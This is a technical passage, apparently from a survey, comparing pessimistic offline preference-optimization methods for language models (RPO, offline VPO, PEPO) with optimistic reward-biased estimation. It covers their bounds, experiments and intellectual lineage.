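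Zhan and colleagues suggested the same change for preferences, using a Lagrange multiplier to turn membership of the set into a term of the objective. On the scale of the summed log-likelihood, this gives

$$\max_\pi\min_r\Big\{\ell(r,\mathcal D)+\alpha\big(\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}[r]-\mathbb E_{y\sim\text{ref}}[r]\big)\Big\}.$$

They offered it as a practical substitute for their main algorithm and proved no bound for it.

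### Regularized Preference Optimization

In their 2024 work on overoptimization, Liu and colleagues started from almost the same objective. Their method, Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), adds the KL penalty to the policy's value and solves

$$\max_\pi\min_r\Big\{\ell(r,\mathcal D)+\alpha\big(J(r,\pi)-\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}[r]\big)\Big\}.$$

They average the log-likelihood over the $N$ comparisons and write the coefficient as $\eta$, so $\alpha=N\eta$. They call the calibration policy a baseline policy, $\pi_{\text{base}}$. Subtracting its average reward has the same effect as allowing only rewards for which that average is zero.

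The KL penalty makes the problem tractable. Suppose for the moment that the learner may swap the maximum and the minimum. The inner problem is then to find the best policy for a given reward, which has a known solution, and its value is $J^*(r)$. What remains is a single fit with a penalty on high value:

$$\min_r\Big\{\ell(r,\mathcal D)+\alpha\big(J^*(r)-\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}[r]\big)\Big\}.$$

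Rewriting the reward in terms of its optimal policy, as in the online case, turns this into

$$\min_\pi\Big\{\text{DPO loss}(\pi)-\alpha\beta\,\mathbb E_{x,\;y\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]\Big\}.$$

The second term is the loss used in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate given responses. The penalty on the value of the best policy therefore trains the model to imitate the baseline. Liu and colleagues use the preferred responses in the dataset as the baseline. DPO already computes the log-probabilities of these responses, so the extra term adds almost no computation.

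The imitation term also changes the direction of the DPO step, which tuning $\beta$ cannot do. For each comparison, a DPO step pushes the preferred response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down, and $\beta$ affects only the size of the step. The loss can decrease even while both probabilities fall, provided the rejected one falls faster. The imitation term adds an upward push to the preferred response alone.

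### The three-response example

Recall the dataset with one comparison, in which response A, with a true reward of 1, beat response B, with 0.5. Response C has a true reward of 0 and appears in no comparison. Since the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the DPO loss is

$$\log\Big(1+\Big(\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi(A)}\Big)^{\beta}\Big),$$

which does not involve C and so leaves DPO free to favour it. The KL penalty behind DPO does not prevent this. With a single comparison, the likelihood keeps improving as the reward gap between A and B grows, and an infinite gap overwhelms any finite price on leaving the reference policy.

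RPO with the preferred response as its baseline adds $-\alpha\beta\log\pi(A)$. Any positive $\alpha$ then leaves one solution, which gives A a probability of 1.

The result depends on the baseline. Suppose the baseline is the reference policy, with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and let $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.1$. The solution then has probabilities of about 0.87, 0.03 and 0.10. Its average true reward is 0.88, up from the reference policy's 0.675, but the probability of C is still exactly 0.1.

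There is a general reason for this. The derivative of $J^*$ with respect to the reward of a response $y$ is $\pi_r(y)$, and the derivative of $\ell$ is the number of comparisons that $r$ predicts $y$ would win minus the number it did win. For one prompt and unrestricted rewards, setting the total derivative to zero gives

$$\hat\pi(y)=\pi_{\text{base}}(y)+\frac{\text{actual wins of }y-\text{predicted wins of }y}{\alpha}.$$

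A response that nobody has compared has no wins of either kind, so the policy produces it as often as the baseline does. If the baseline never produces it, neither will the policy. This protects against C, but it would also exclude C if C were the best of the three. In a neural network, responses share parameters, so the formula no longer holds exactly.

### Offline VPO and its saddle point

Cen and colleagues reach the same loss from the other direction. They begin with the value-biased fit and, for a fixed dataset, reverse the sign:

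$$\hat r=\arg\min_r\big\{\ell(r,\mathcal D)+\alpha J^*(r)\big\},$$

over rewards that average zero under the calibration policy. The learned policy $\hat\pi$ is the optimal one for $\hat r$. If the calibration responses are the preferred ones, this is RPO. If they come from the reference policy, the added term is, up to a constant, $\alpha\beta$ times the KL divergence of the reference policy from the learned one. It averages over the reference policy's responses, unlike the KL penalty in $J$, which averages over the learned policy's.

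It is not obvious that this is pessimism in the older sense, since the fit lowers the value of the best policy and never looks for the worst reward for a given policy. Cen and colleagues answer with a saddle-point argument. The function $\ell(r,\mathcal D)+\alpha J(r,\pi)$ is convex in $r$ and strongly concave in $\pi$, and they prove that neither side can gain by deviating from $(\hat r,\hat\pi)$. No other policy does better against $\hat r$, and no other reward makes the sum smaller against $\hat\pi$. It follows that

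$$\hat\pi\in\arg\max_\pi\min_r\Big\{J(r,\pi)+\frac1\alpha\,\ell(r,\mathcal D)\Big\}.$$

For each policy, the inner minimum is equivalent to minimizing over a confidence set whose margin depends on the policy and on $\alpha$. The learner never computes this margin. Uehara and Sun's method, by contrast, uses the same margin for all policies.

Both papers need convexity for this step. Without it, the maximin value can be lower than the minimax value, and the policy that is best for the fitted reward may not be the one with the best worst case over all plausible rewards. The policy with the best worst case might be a compromise between two candidate rewards, while the other is optimized for only one. Liu and colleagues assume that the reward class is compact and "convex-like". For any two rewards and any weights, the class must contain a third reward whose objective is no higher than the weighted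 average of theirs, whatever the policy. Linear rewards satisfy this, because the average of two linear rewards is linear. So does the class of all functions with a given Lipschitz bound, which limits how steeply they can change.

The functions that networks of a fixed architecture can represent generally do not form a convex set, because the average of two networks' outputs is usually a function that no single network of that architecture can produce. The practical loss is still well defined for a language model, but the theorem connecting it to the worst-case objective does not apply.

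### Guarantees and coverage

Liu and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and $R$ and compare the learned policy with any target policy $\pi$ by average true reward. For a candidate reward $r$, let $e_r(y,y')$ be its error in predicting the true reward difference between $y$ and $y'$. Their coverage coefficient, which they take from Zhan and colleagues, is

$$C_\pi=\max\left\{0,\;\sup_r\frac{\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[e_r(y,y')\big]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{(y,y')\sim\text{data}}\big[e_r(y,y')^2\big]}}\right\}.$$

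$C_\pi$ is large if some reward is accurate on pairs like those in the dataset but still overrates the baseline relative to the target. In the three-response example with A as the baseline, $C_\pi$ is zero for the policy that always plays A. For a policy that plays C, it is infinite if the reward class is rich enough, because no comparison limits the error on C.

The proof removes the learned policy from the problem in two moves. The learned policy has the best worst-case score, so its score is at least the target's. And because the true reward is one of the candidates, that score can't exceed the learned policy's true performance by more than the true reward's loss divided by $\alpha$. The remaining gap depends only on how wrong a reward can be about the target while fitting the data. Let $\Delta$ be its root-mean-square error on the data, $L$ the logarithm of the size of the reward class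 divided by the allowed failure probability, and $k=(1+e^R)^{-2}$. The gap is then at most

$$\max_\Delta\Big\{C_\pi\Delta-\frac{2Nk^2}{\alpha}\Delta^2\Big\}+\frac{3L}{\alpha}\;\le\;\frac{\alpha C_\pi^2}{8Nk^2}+\frac{3L}{\alpha},$$

plus $\beta$ times the target's KL divergence from the reference policy. A weight proportional to $\sqrt N$ balances the two terms, and with $\beta=1/\sqrt N$ the total shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$.

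The guarantee for offline VPO has the same rate but requires better coverage than it first appears to. It covers linear rewards with $d$ features. One factor in the bound measures how well the data cover the optimal policy. Another measures the distance between the average features of the learned policy and those of the calibration policy:

$$\kappa_{\mathcal D}=\Big\|\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[\phi]-\mathbb E_{\pi_{\text{cal}}}[\phi]\Big\|_{(\Sigma_{\mathcal D}+I/N)^{-1}}.$$

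The norm gives extra weight to directions in which the data vary little. The bound includes a term proportional to $\kappa_{\mathcal D}^2/\sqrt N$, and the theorem does not show that the penalty keeps $\kappa_{\mathcal D}$ small. If the data do not cover some direction at all, the only general limit on $\kappa_{\mathcal D}^2$ is $4N$, so the term could grow with $N$. A useful bound therefore requires data that cover both the learned policy and the optimal one, and nobody can ensure such coverage before training.

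| | RPO | Offline VPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reward class | general, with limited complexity | linear |
| Compared with | any target policy, by reward alone | the optimal policy, by KL-regularized value |
| The data must cover | the target and the baseline | the optimal policy and the learned one |
| Weight $\alpha$ | $\sqrt{24NL}/(1+e^R)^2$ | $\sqrt N$ |
| Exponential factor | $(1+e^R)^2$ | $e^C$, with rewards between $-C$ and $C$ |

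The exponential factors have the same source as $e^{2C}$ in the online bound. Neither contains the factor $e^{C/\beta}$ that VPO has online, because a fixed dataset does not depend on the learner's current policy.

With two corrections, both factors are roughly the exponential of the largest possible reward difference. First, Liu and colleagues use a loose bound on the slope of the logistic function, and using the exact minimum slope would replace $(1+e^R)^2$ with $e^R+2+e^{-R}$. Second, the factor in the VPO theorem seems too small, since two rewards between $-C$ and $C$ can differ by $2C$, and the online proof does use $e^{2C}$.

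For 60,000 comparisons with $R=2$, $C_\pi=2$ and $L=20$, the published RPO bound is about 3.9 before the KL term, although no policy can lose more than 2. The correction sharpens the constant and lowers this figure to about 0.53.

### The 2024 experiments

In small simulations with 10 and 50 responses, offline VPO stayed closer to the optimum than maximum likelihood did at every dataset size. Cen and colleagues then trained three language models, Llama-2-7B-chat, Llama-2-13B-chat and Flan-T5-XL, on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They paired each correct answer with each of three wrong ones. They compared VPO with DPO and identity preference optimization (IPO), a variant that avoids the Bradley–Terry model. They trained for 3,000 steps and tested on 1,172 held-out questions every 500 steps.

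VPO was the most accurate on all three models. DPO's accuracy dropped sharply after about 1,000 steps and kept falling, while VPO's held steady. Pessimism should produce this behaviour, but the calibration policy in this experiment was the set of correct answers. VPO was therefore DPO plus ordinary supervised training on the right letter, and the comparison did not include supervised training alone. The results show that the extra term stops DPO from deteriorating, but not how much of the benefit comes from pessimism and how much from training on the correct answers.

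Liu and colleagues tested RPO on two 7-billion-parameter models from the Zephyr series. They trained the "beta" model on UltraFeedback (about 60,000 prompts) and the "gemma" model on a mixture of about 7,000 comparisons. They set $\eta=0.005$ for both. For UltraFeedback this corresponds to $\alpha\approx300$, which is of the same order as $\sqrt N\approx245$ and so not far from the theoretical weight.

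| | DPO, beta | RPO, beta | DPO, gemma | RPO, gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench score (1 to 10) | 7.278 | 7.381 | 7.688 | 7.916 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled (%) | 21.15 | 23.28 | 15.36 | 15.51 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw (%) | 17.27 | 21.01 | 13.69 | 13.85 |

RPO is ahead in every row, but most of the differences are small. On AlpacaEval, the gemma models are nearly tied. On held-out prompts from the training datasets, GPT-4 preferred RPO to DPO 56% of the time for beta and 54% for gemma. Each figure comes from 150 prompts, so its standard error is about four points. The officially released Zephyr-7B-beta was also trained on UltraFeedback with DPO, but its length-controlled win rate is only 13.20%. That is eight points below the DPO model in the table, a larger gap than the two points the imitation term added.

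In a further test, the gemma model trained using RPO, with the imitation term averaged over response length, scored 49.9% on the grade-school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, compared with 45.3% for DPO and 45.4% before preference training. On ARC-Challenge, RPO scored 49.8% and DPO 50.0%. Both scored 54.2% on basic Python problems, though RPO led by 2.4 points on a stricter version of the test.

Liu and colleagues also found that the preferred responses became steadily less likely during DPO training and stayed notably more likely under RPO than under DPO. This is weak evidence of less overoptimization, because RPO directly trains the model to make those responses likely, though Liu and colleagues read it as direct evidence. A stronger test would track the true quality of responses as training continues, as Cen and colleagues did for multiple-choice accuracy.

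### Later tests and other forms of pessimism

RPO also outperformed DPO in an independent comparison. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) trained Alpaca-7B with both methods and measured their win rates against other algorithms. In three match-ups, RPO won 71%, 67% and 30% of its comparisons, while DPO won 66%, 62% and 26%. Both did better than PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, but one opponent beat both by a wide margin. The paper also lists weaknesses of DPO-type methods, including overfitting to the preference data and a bias toward responses unlike those in it. Its proposed method lowers estimated values only for responses outside the range of the data, so the optimum among responses within that range does not change.

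Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, criticize RPO's guarantee because it assumes access to a baseline policy that the data cover well. They argue that developers often lack one. UltraFeedback, for example, contains responses from many models, some of them proprietary, and a developer can't compute the probabilities those models assign. They raise the same objection to $\chi^2$PO, a method by Audrey Huang and colleagues that uses a stronger divergence penalty and assumes that the reference policy generated the data.

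The objection is weaker against RPO as Liu and colleagues ran it. The imitation loss needs only samples from the baseline, not its probabilities, and the preferred responses are such samples. The data also cover these responses well, because if both responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution, a given response can be at most twice as common among the winners as in the data overall. It is still unclear whether the data cover a policy worth matching.

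Barla and colleagues propose an alternative, PEPO, which measures uncertainty by the disagreement between models. It splits the comparisons into disjoint subsets and trains a small DPO-style adapter on each, with a slightly more cautious loss. It then gives every response a probability proportional to the lowest that any adapter assigns, up to a correction for each prompt. A response therefore becomes unlikely if only one adapter gives it a high probability. Computing these probabilities exactly would require a sum over all possible responses, so PEPO draws a response from one adapter and accepts or rejects it, which takes longer when the adapters disagree. The guarantee requires coverage of only a single policy, but it holds for finite sets of prompts and responses, without generalization between them. In experiments, PEPO consistently improved on DPO for models with 7 to 34 billion parameters.

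Other researchers fit the reward without a value penalty and apply pessimism while training the policy. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to discard information irrelevant to preferences. In the reward model's internal representation, responses that exploit the reward are outliers, far from the responses the model gave before reinforcement learning. During policy training, they subtract from the reward a penalty based on this distance, and they prove that this is equivalent to a pessimistic objective in that representation. The penalty is computed on the policy's current responses, so it can counter behavior that appears partway through training. RPO and offline VPO can't do this because they never sample from the policy during training. Miao and colleagues still describe reward hacking as a critical challenge.

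### Who penalized value first?

Cen and colleagues write that VPO broadens reward-biased exploration "to the offline setting and RLHF for the first time". This is plausible as a claim about where the idea came from, since they obtain the offline objective by changing a sign in the older objective. RPO did not originate that way. The RPO paper cites neither Kumar and Becker nor the bandit work, and it cites *Maximize to Explore* only for a lemma in a proof, although the two papers share four authors.

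That claim is too strong if it is about the objective itself. Xie and colleagues combined a data-fitting loss with a penalty on value in 2021, and Cen and colleagues list that work among earlier regularization schemes. Zhan and colleagues proposed the same combination for preference data in 2023. RPO appeared in the same month as VPO, and Cen and colleagues acknowledge it as concurrent. The earlier objectives penalize the value of a given policy in the fit and do the maximization over policies outside it, whereas VPO puts $J^*$ inside the fit. Under the convexity condition, the two forms select the same policy.

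The final loss also had precedents. In February 2024, Arka Pal and colleagues added a term to DPO to stop preferred responses from becoming less likely. In April, Richard Yuanzhe Pang and colleagues combined DPO with an imitation loss on preferred solutions to reasoning problems. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) calls this second method Reasoning Preference Optimization and, confusingly, also abbreviates it to RPO. The method's loss divides the log-probability by the length of the response, as Liu and colleagues did in their mathematics and coding tests. Both Pal's and Pang's groups introduced the term to fix a fault they had observed in training, whereas VPO and Liu and colleagues' RPO derived it from a penalty on reward functions that predict high value.

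## What the optimistic and pessimistic objectives share and where they differ

Offline VPO and RPO subtract the value term that Kumar and Becker added. The table compares the methods by the error they correct, the optimization they require, how the value term's weight grows when the log-likelihood is summed over the data, and where the data comes from.

| Method | Error corrected | Optimization | Weight $\alpha$ | Data |
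|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Becker | values stay too low | maximize over model and policy | grows without limit, but more slowly than $t$ | learner gathers them |
| Bandit RBMLE | values stay too low | maximize over model and policy | $\log t$, or $\sqrt t$ if arms share features | learner gathers them |
| MEX | values stay too low | maximize over model and policy | $\sqrt K$ for $K$ episodes | learner gathers them |
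| Online VPO | values stay too low | maximize over reward and policy | $\sqrt T$ for $T$ rounds, up to a logarithm | learner gathers them |
| Offline VPO and RPO | values come out too high | game between policy and reward | $\sqrt N$ for $N$ comparisons | fixed |

### Errors in opposite directions

In Kumar and Becker's setting, feedback corrects overestimates of the optimal value but can leave underestimates in place, so the estimate can settle below the true value but never above it.

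With a fixed dataset the error runs the other way. For any single policy, $J(r,\pi)$ is an average of rewards minus a KL penalty that does not involve $r$, so it is linear in $r$ up to a constant. $J^*$ is the maximum of these functions over all policies, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. If the estimate $\hat r$ equals the true reward $r^*$ on average, Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb E\big[J^*(\hat r)\big]\ \ge\ J^*\big(\mathbb E[\hat r]\big)=J^*(r^*).$$

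Suppose ten responses all have a true reward of zero, and the learner estimates each reward with independent standard normal noise. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the ten is 1.54 on average. A KL penalty reduces this error. With a uniform reference policy, the estimated $J^*$ is still about 1.3 too high on average at $\beta=0.1$, but only 0.045 too high at $\beta=10$. Calibration doesn't help, because the average estimate under a fixed calibration policy is already correct in expectation. Bradley–Terry estimates are not exactly unbiased, and their errors can be much larger. After a single comparison, the maximum likelihood estimate of the reward gap between the two responses is infinite.

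The error does no harm in this example because all ten responses are equally good. It does harm if one response has a true reward of 1 that is estimated without error, and the other nine have a true reward of 0. The highest of the nine noisy estimates then exceeds 1 about 79% of the time, and when it does, the learner picks a worthless response.

An online learner makes the same overestimates at first, but feedback corrects them. Suppose ten arms each have a true mean reward of zero, and a certainty-equivalent learner pulls each one once and then keeps pulling whichever has the highest average. That average falls toward zero, the learner switches if another arm now looks better, and eventually the highest estimate is close to zero. Feedback doesn't correct the underestimates, which an offline learner also has. Pessimism protects against the overestimates but can make the underestimates worse.

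### A joint maximum and a game

The change of sign also changes the kind of problem the learner solves. Suppose two arms have rewards with unit-variance Gaussian noise. Arm 1 has averaged 0.6 over 100 pulls, arm 2 has averaged 0.9 over 4, and the weight is $\alpha=4$. Their Gaussian indices $p+\alpha/(2N)$ are 0.62 and 1.40, so an optimistic learner plays arm 2. With the sign of the $\alpha$ term reversed, the indices are 0.58 and 0.40, so a learner that has to pick one arm plays arm 1.

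The pessimistic objective allows a third choice. Let a policy play arm $a$ with probability $\pi_a$. If the model shifts that arm's mean by $\delta_a$, the policy's value changes by $\pi_a\delta_a$, and the loss of fit, converted into units of value, is $N_a\delta_a^2/(2\alpha)$. The most favourable and least favourable shifts both have size $\alpha\pi_a/N_a$, which gives the policy a score of

$$\sum_a\pi_ap_a\ \pm\ \frac\alpha2\sum_a\frac{\pi_a^2}{N_a}.$$

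The objective is convex in $\pi$ with the plus sign, so its maximum is always at a single arm. With the minus sign it is concave, and the maximum can be a mixture. In this example, the best policy for the minus sign plays arm 1 about 67% of the time and arm 2 about 33%, and scores 0.636, more than either arm alone.

The mixture does better because the errors in the two averages are independent. Its estimated value of 0.698 has a standard error of 0.18, compared with 0.5 for arm 2 alone. At the saddle point, the least favourable model gives both arms a mean of 0.573. Every split between the arms is equally good under that model, so the 67-to-33 split can only be found by solving the game. The KL penalty in VPO and RPO makes the optimal policy under the fitted model unique. With an even reference policy and $\beta=0.1$, the fitted rewards differ slightly, and the optimal policy under them splits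 62 to 38.

The order of optimizing over models and policies matters for pessimism but not for optimism, where both steps are maximums and always commute. Suppose there are two responses and only two possible reward functions, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, which fit the data equally well. The best policy has expected reward 1 under either function, so the fit with a penalty on $J^*$ may return either. The learner then always gives one response, whose true reward may be 0. Choosing each response half the time would guarantee an expected reward of 0.5. If the class also contained the average of the two functions, $(0.5,0.5)$, the fit would return it, because its optimal value is only 0.5. The convexity conditions in the VPO and RPO proofs ensure that the class contains such averages.

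The optimistic problem is simpler to state than the pessimistic one but harder to solve. Both $\ell$ and $J^*$ are convex in the reward, so the pessimistic objective $\ell+\alpha J^*$ is too, and over a convex class gradient descent with suitable step sizes approaches its minimum. The optimistic objective $\ell-\alpha J^*$ subtracts one convex function from another, so it can have several local solutions. If arm 2 had averaged 0.5 instead of 0.9, it would have two. One raises arm 1 to 0.64 and has a score of 0.62, and the other raises arm 2 to 1.5 and has a score of 1.0. A gradient search that starts from the maximum likelihood estimate, where arm 1 looks better, ends at the first solution, which is worse, and the learner doesn't explore. For neural networks neither problem is convex in the parameters, so pessimism keeps only part of this advantage.

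### The weights on a common scale

The square roots in the table come from the same calculation. Dividing the regret bound for MEX by the number of episodes gives the average loss per episode, which can stand beside RPO's bound on the loss of its final policy without the KL term:

$$\underbrace{\frac C\alpha+\frac{\alpha d}{4K}}_{\text{MEX, per episode}}\qquad\qquad\underbrace{\frac{3L}\alpha+\frac{\alpha C_\pi^2}{8Nk^2}}_{\text{RPO}}$$

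$C$ and $L$ limit how much worse the true model can fit than its rivals by chance, and $k$ depends only on the range of the rewards. The eluder coefficient $d$ and the coverage coefficient $C_\pi$ both limit how wrong a model can be about a policy of interest while still fitting the data. The important difference is the policy, which is the learner's next one for MEX and a fixed target for RPO. Both bounds are smallest when the weight grows like the square root of the amount of data. For bandits with a fixed gap between arms, the weight only needs to grow like $\log t$, because moderate evidence is enough to reject an inferior arm.

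All these weights grow more slowly than the amount of data, as Kumar and Becker required in 1982. They also required the weight to grow without limit, which MEX and online VPO satisfy only across runs of different planned lengths. In a run planned for 10,000 episodes, MEX applies its full weight before it has any data. If the run continued past its planned end, that constant weight could not rule out permanent lock-in.

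Kumar and Becker's conditions concern a controller that runs forever, but each has a counterpart for a fixed dataset. An example from Chen and colleagues, with $N-1$ samples from an arm worth 1 and one sample from an arm worth 0, shows why the weight $\alpha$ must grow with the dataset. If the noise is standard normal, the saddle-point policy uses the worse arm only when that arm's one sample $z$ exceeds about 1, and then with probability about $(z-1)/\alpha$, so the expected loss is about $0.083/\alpha$. With $\alpha=4$ the loss stays at about 0.02 however large the dataset becomes, but with $\alpha=\sqrt N$ it goes to zero as $N$ grows.

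A weight proportional to the amount of data is too large. With $\alpha=N$ and equal amounts of data on two arms with means of 1 and 0.5, the pessimistic policy plays the worse arm 37.5% of the time, even when both sample averages equal the true means. An online learner with a linearly growing weight also spends a fixed share of its time on an inferior arm, as in the three-model example for the 1982 estimator, but there the cause is a model that predicts too high a reward.

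Weights that grow at the same rate can differ enormously in size. For 10,000 observations, the weights for linear bandits and offline VPO are both 100. RPO's theorem gives 31 if rewards range from 0 to 2 and $L=20$. Online VPO's theorem gives about 0.00006 for ten features, $C=1$, $\beta=0.1$ and the reference policy as calibration policy. The bandit theorem multiplies $\log t$, which is about 9, by at least 2,560 when the gap is 0.1, so the weight is at least about 23,600. The rewards also have different scales, so these figures are only roughly comparable, but reward scale cannot account for a range of more than eight orders of magnitude.

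In practice, researchers often average the log-likelihood but fix the coefficient of the value term, which makes $\alpha$ proportional to the number of comparisons. Liu and colleagues used the same coefficient for both of their RPO datasets, so $\alpha$ is about 300 for the 60,000 UltraFeedback comparisons and 35 for the mixture of 7,000. Under a square-root rule, $\alpha$ would be only 2.9 times as large for the larger dataset, instead of 8.6 times. Two datasets are too few to show which rule works better, but a developer who keeps the same coefficient as datasets grow departs from both RPO's theorem and the 1982 condition.

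### Gathered and fixed data

Suppose the true mean of arm 2 in the two-arm example is 0.3, and its average of 0.9 was luck. The optimistic learner keeps $\alpha=4$ and pulls the arm. If the new rewards average 0.3, the arm's index falls below arm 1's after ten more pulls, by which point the learner has lost 3 units of reward. If the true mean is instead 0.9, the same pulls lead the learner to an arm that yields 0.3 more on every later pull.

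If the data are fixed, the optimistic choice loses 0.3 each time the policy acts, and no new data will correct the error. The pessimistic mixture loses about 0.1 each time if arm 2 is worth 0.3, and about 0.2 if it is worth 0.9. This loss is also permanent, but it is smaller than the worst loss from committing to either arm.

A learner with a simulator needs neither an optimistic nor a pessimistic bias, because it can collect more data wherever coverage is poor. Chen and colleagues report that certainty equivalence is statistically optimal with a simulator for problems with finitely many states and actions. The sign of the bias therefore depends on how the learner gets its data, and the likelihood can be the same in all three settings.

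In RLHF, the online learner treats the calibration responses as familiar responses to improve on, whereas the offline learner treats them as a safe default, which the data have to cover. Chen and colleagues point out that keeping the calibration policy fixed can hinder online exploration. They describe a 2025 refinement by Li and Yan, who use the learner's current policy for calibration and compare a response from it with one from the previous policy. The bonus then favours rewards under which the current policy could improve most. For a multi-armed bandit, this method's regret is of order $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, or about $T^{0.52}$ at $\beta=0.1$, without VPO's exponential dependence on $1/\beta$. An offline learner cannot use this method because no one compares the responses its changing policy would produce.

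Many projects fall between these cases. A developer may start from a stored dataset, collect new comparisons in a few rounds and then release a model. Chi and colleagues list learning from both stored and new data among recent areas of interest, and Liu and colleagues suggest combining RPO with exploratory data collection. Given the differences described above, a reasonable approach would be to use a bonus for policies that only gather comparisons and a penalty for the policy that users will receive. Xie and colleagues did part of this in their XPO experiment by reducing the bonus to zero in the last round, but no experiment described here has tested the full combination.

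### Descent through the online methods

Authorship and citations support the claim that VPO descends directly from the 1982 estimator. Kumar, who introduced that estimator with Becker, co-authored the 2020 work on bandits. Liu and colleagues discuss the 1982 method and its bandit successors in their paper on MEX. Cen and colleagues cite all of this work and name reward-biased estimation as the motivation for VPO. They take the logic of their online regret proof from MEX, whose finite-time argument is very different from the 1982 argument. Changing one sign in the online objective gives the offline one.

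Two later surveys seem to support this history, but not independently, because Yuejie Chi is an author of both and of the VPO paper. The 2025 tutorial by Chi and colleagues describes the value term as "motivated by the effectiveness of reward-biased MLE in online RL" and then gives it both signs. The 2026 monograph by Chen and colleagues also cites Kumar and Becker at this point.

The monograph credits Kumar and Becker's 1982 paper only with the optimistic sign, which favours rewards with higher returns. It explains the negative sign by the principle of pessimism from its chapters on offline learning, and it analyses only the online version.

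### A common form from separate starting points

RPO is the best evidence that researchers could reach the same objective in another way, since Liu and colleagues derived it from offline work on planning against the worst plausible reward. Miao and colleagues also used a confidence set to justify their penalty on outlying responses. They assumed that the reward is linear in features from a fixed encoder and took the worst reward in a region around the maximum likelihood estimate.

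RPO has a separate origin, but its authors may still have known of Kumar and Becker's method. Four of them had also written the MEX paper, which discusses that method, so the missing citation in the RPO paper doesn't show what influenced them.

A June 2026 paper offers clearer evidence that the form can arise without the older method. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, never mention reward-biased estimation in their main text. They replace the single reward for each response with a probability distribution and ask what number should stand in for it during policy training. For the optimistic version they use Bayesian inference, treating a response as "optimal" with probability proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$ and averaging over the uncertain reward. For the pessimistic version, an adversary may change the reward distribution but pays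 $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the original. The two effective rewards are

$$\tilde r_{\text{opt}}=\beta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{r/\beta}\big],\qquad\tilde r_{\text{rob}}=-\beta\log\mathbb E\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

For a Gaussian reward with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, these equal $\mu\pm\sigma^2/(2\beta)$. The average of $N$ unit-variance rewards has variance $1/N$, so setting $\beta=1/\alpha$ gives $p\pm\alpha/(2N)$. This is the bandit index with either sign, and it gives the same scores for arm 2 as before, 1.40 and 0.40. Two derivations that don't refer to Kumar and Becker therefore give the same formula as their estimator does for Gaussian arms.

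Hahami and colleagues show that the optimistic and pessimistic effective rewards are exact mirror images around the mean only for symmetric distributions. Suppose eight of ten reward models score a response 1 and the other two score it 0. The mean is 0.8, and with $\beta=0.5$ the optimistic reward is 0.91 and the pessimistic reward is 0.59, so the penalty is about twice the bonus.

Their adversary also distorts each response's reward separately, so the two approaches differ about pessimism even though they agree about optimism. The penalty for distorting a response's reward is weighted by how often the policy gives that response, so the total score is a plain average of the individual scores. Without the KL penalty on the policy, the learner in the two-arm example would always play arm 1, for a score of 0.58. In the likelihood-based game, distorting a response's reward worsens the fit by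 the same amount however rarely the policy gives that response, so spreading probability over both arms protects the learner.

The approaches also differ in what the developer must supply. Hahami and colleagues' method needs a trustworthy distribution of rewards, which an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model doesn't provide. They calculate that a variance estimated from five reward models has a relative error of about 71%. VPO and RPO avoid the need for this distribution by putting the value term directly into the fit. The 2026 paper is purely theoretical, so it gives no evidence about which approach works better.

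### Kinship on the optimistic side only

One can also accept that online VPO descends from reward-biased maximum likelihood estimation and deny that offline VPO and RPO belong to the same family. Kumar and Becker favoured high values to correct a bias that comes from feedback, and a fixed dataset involves no feedback. An offline learner errs in the opposite direction and for a different reason, and the remedy is a game whose solution may be a mixture that no optimistic learner would choose. On this view, the methods share a formula because they all use likelihood to measure fit, much as many unrelated methods add a penalty to a squared error.

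This account explains the differences better than the other two, but it understates how much of the proof is shared. Both proofs start from the fact that the true model is one of the candidates, which keeps an optimistic value from being much too low and a pessimistic score from being much too high. In both cases, the permitted error is the true model's shortfall in log-likelihood divided by the weight $\alpha$, so $\alpha$ has to grow. The proofs differ after this step, because Kumar and Becker can rely on closed-loop identification, while the offline proofs have to assume that the data cover a good policy.
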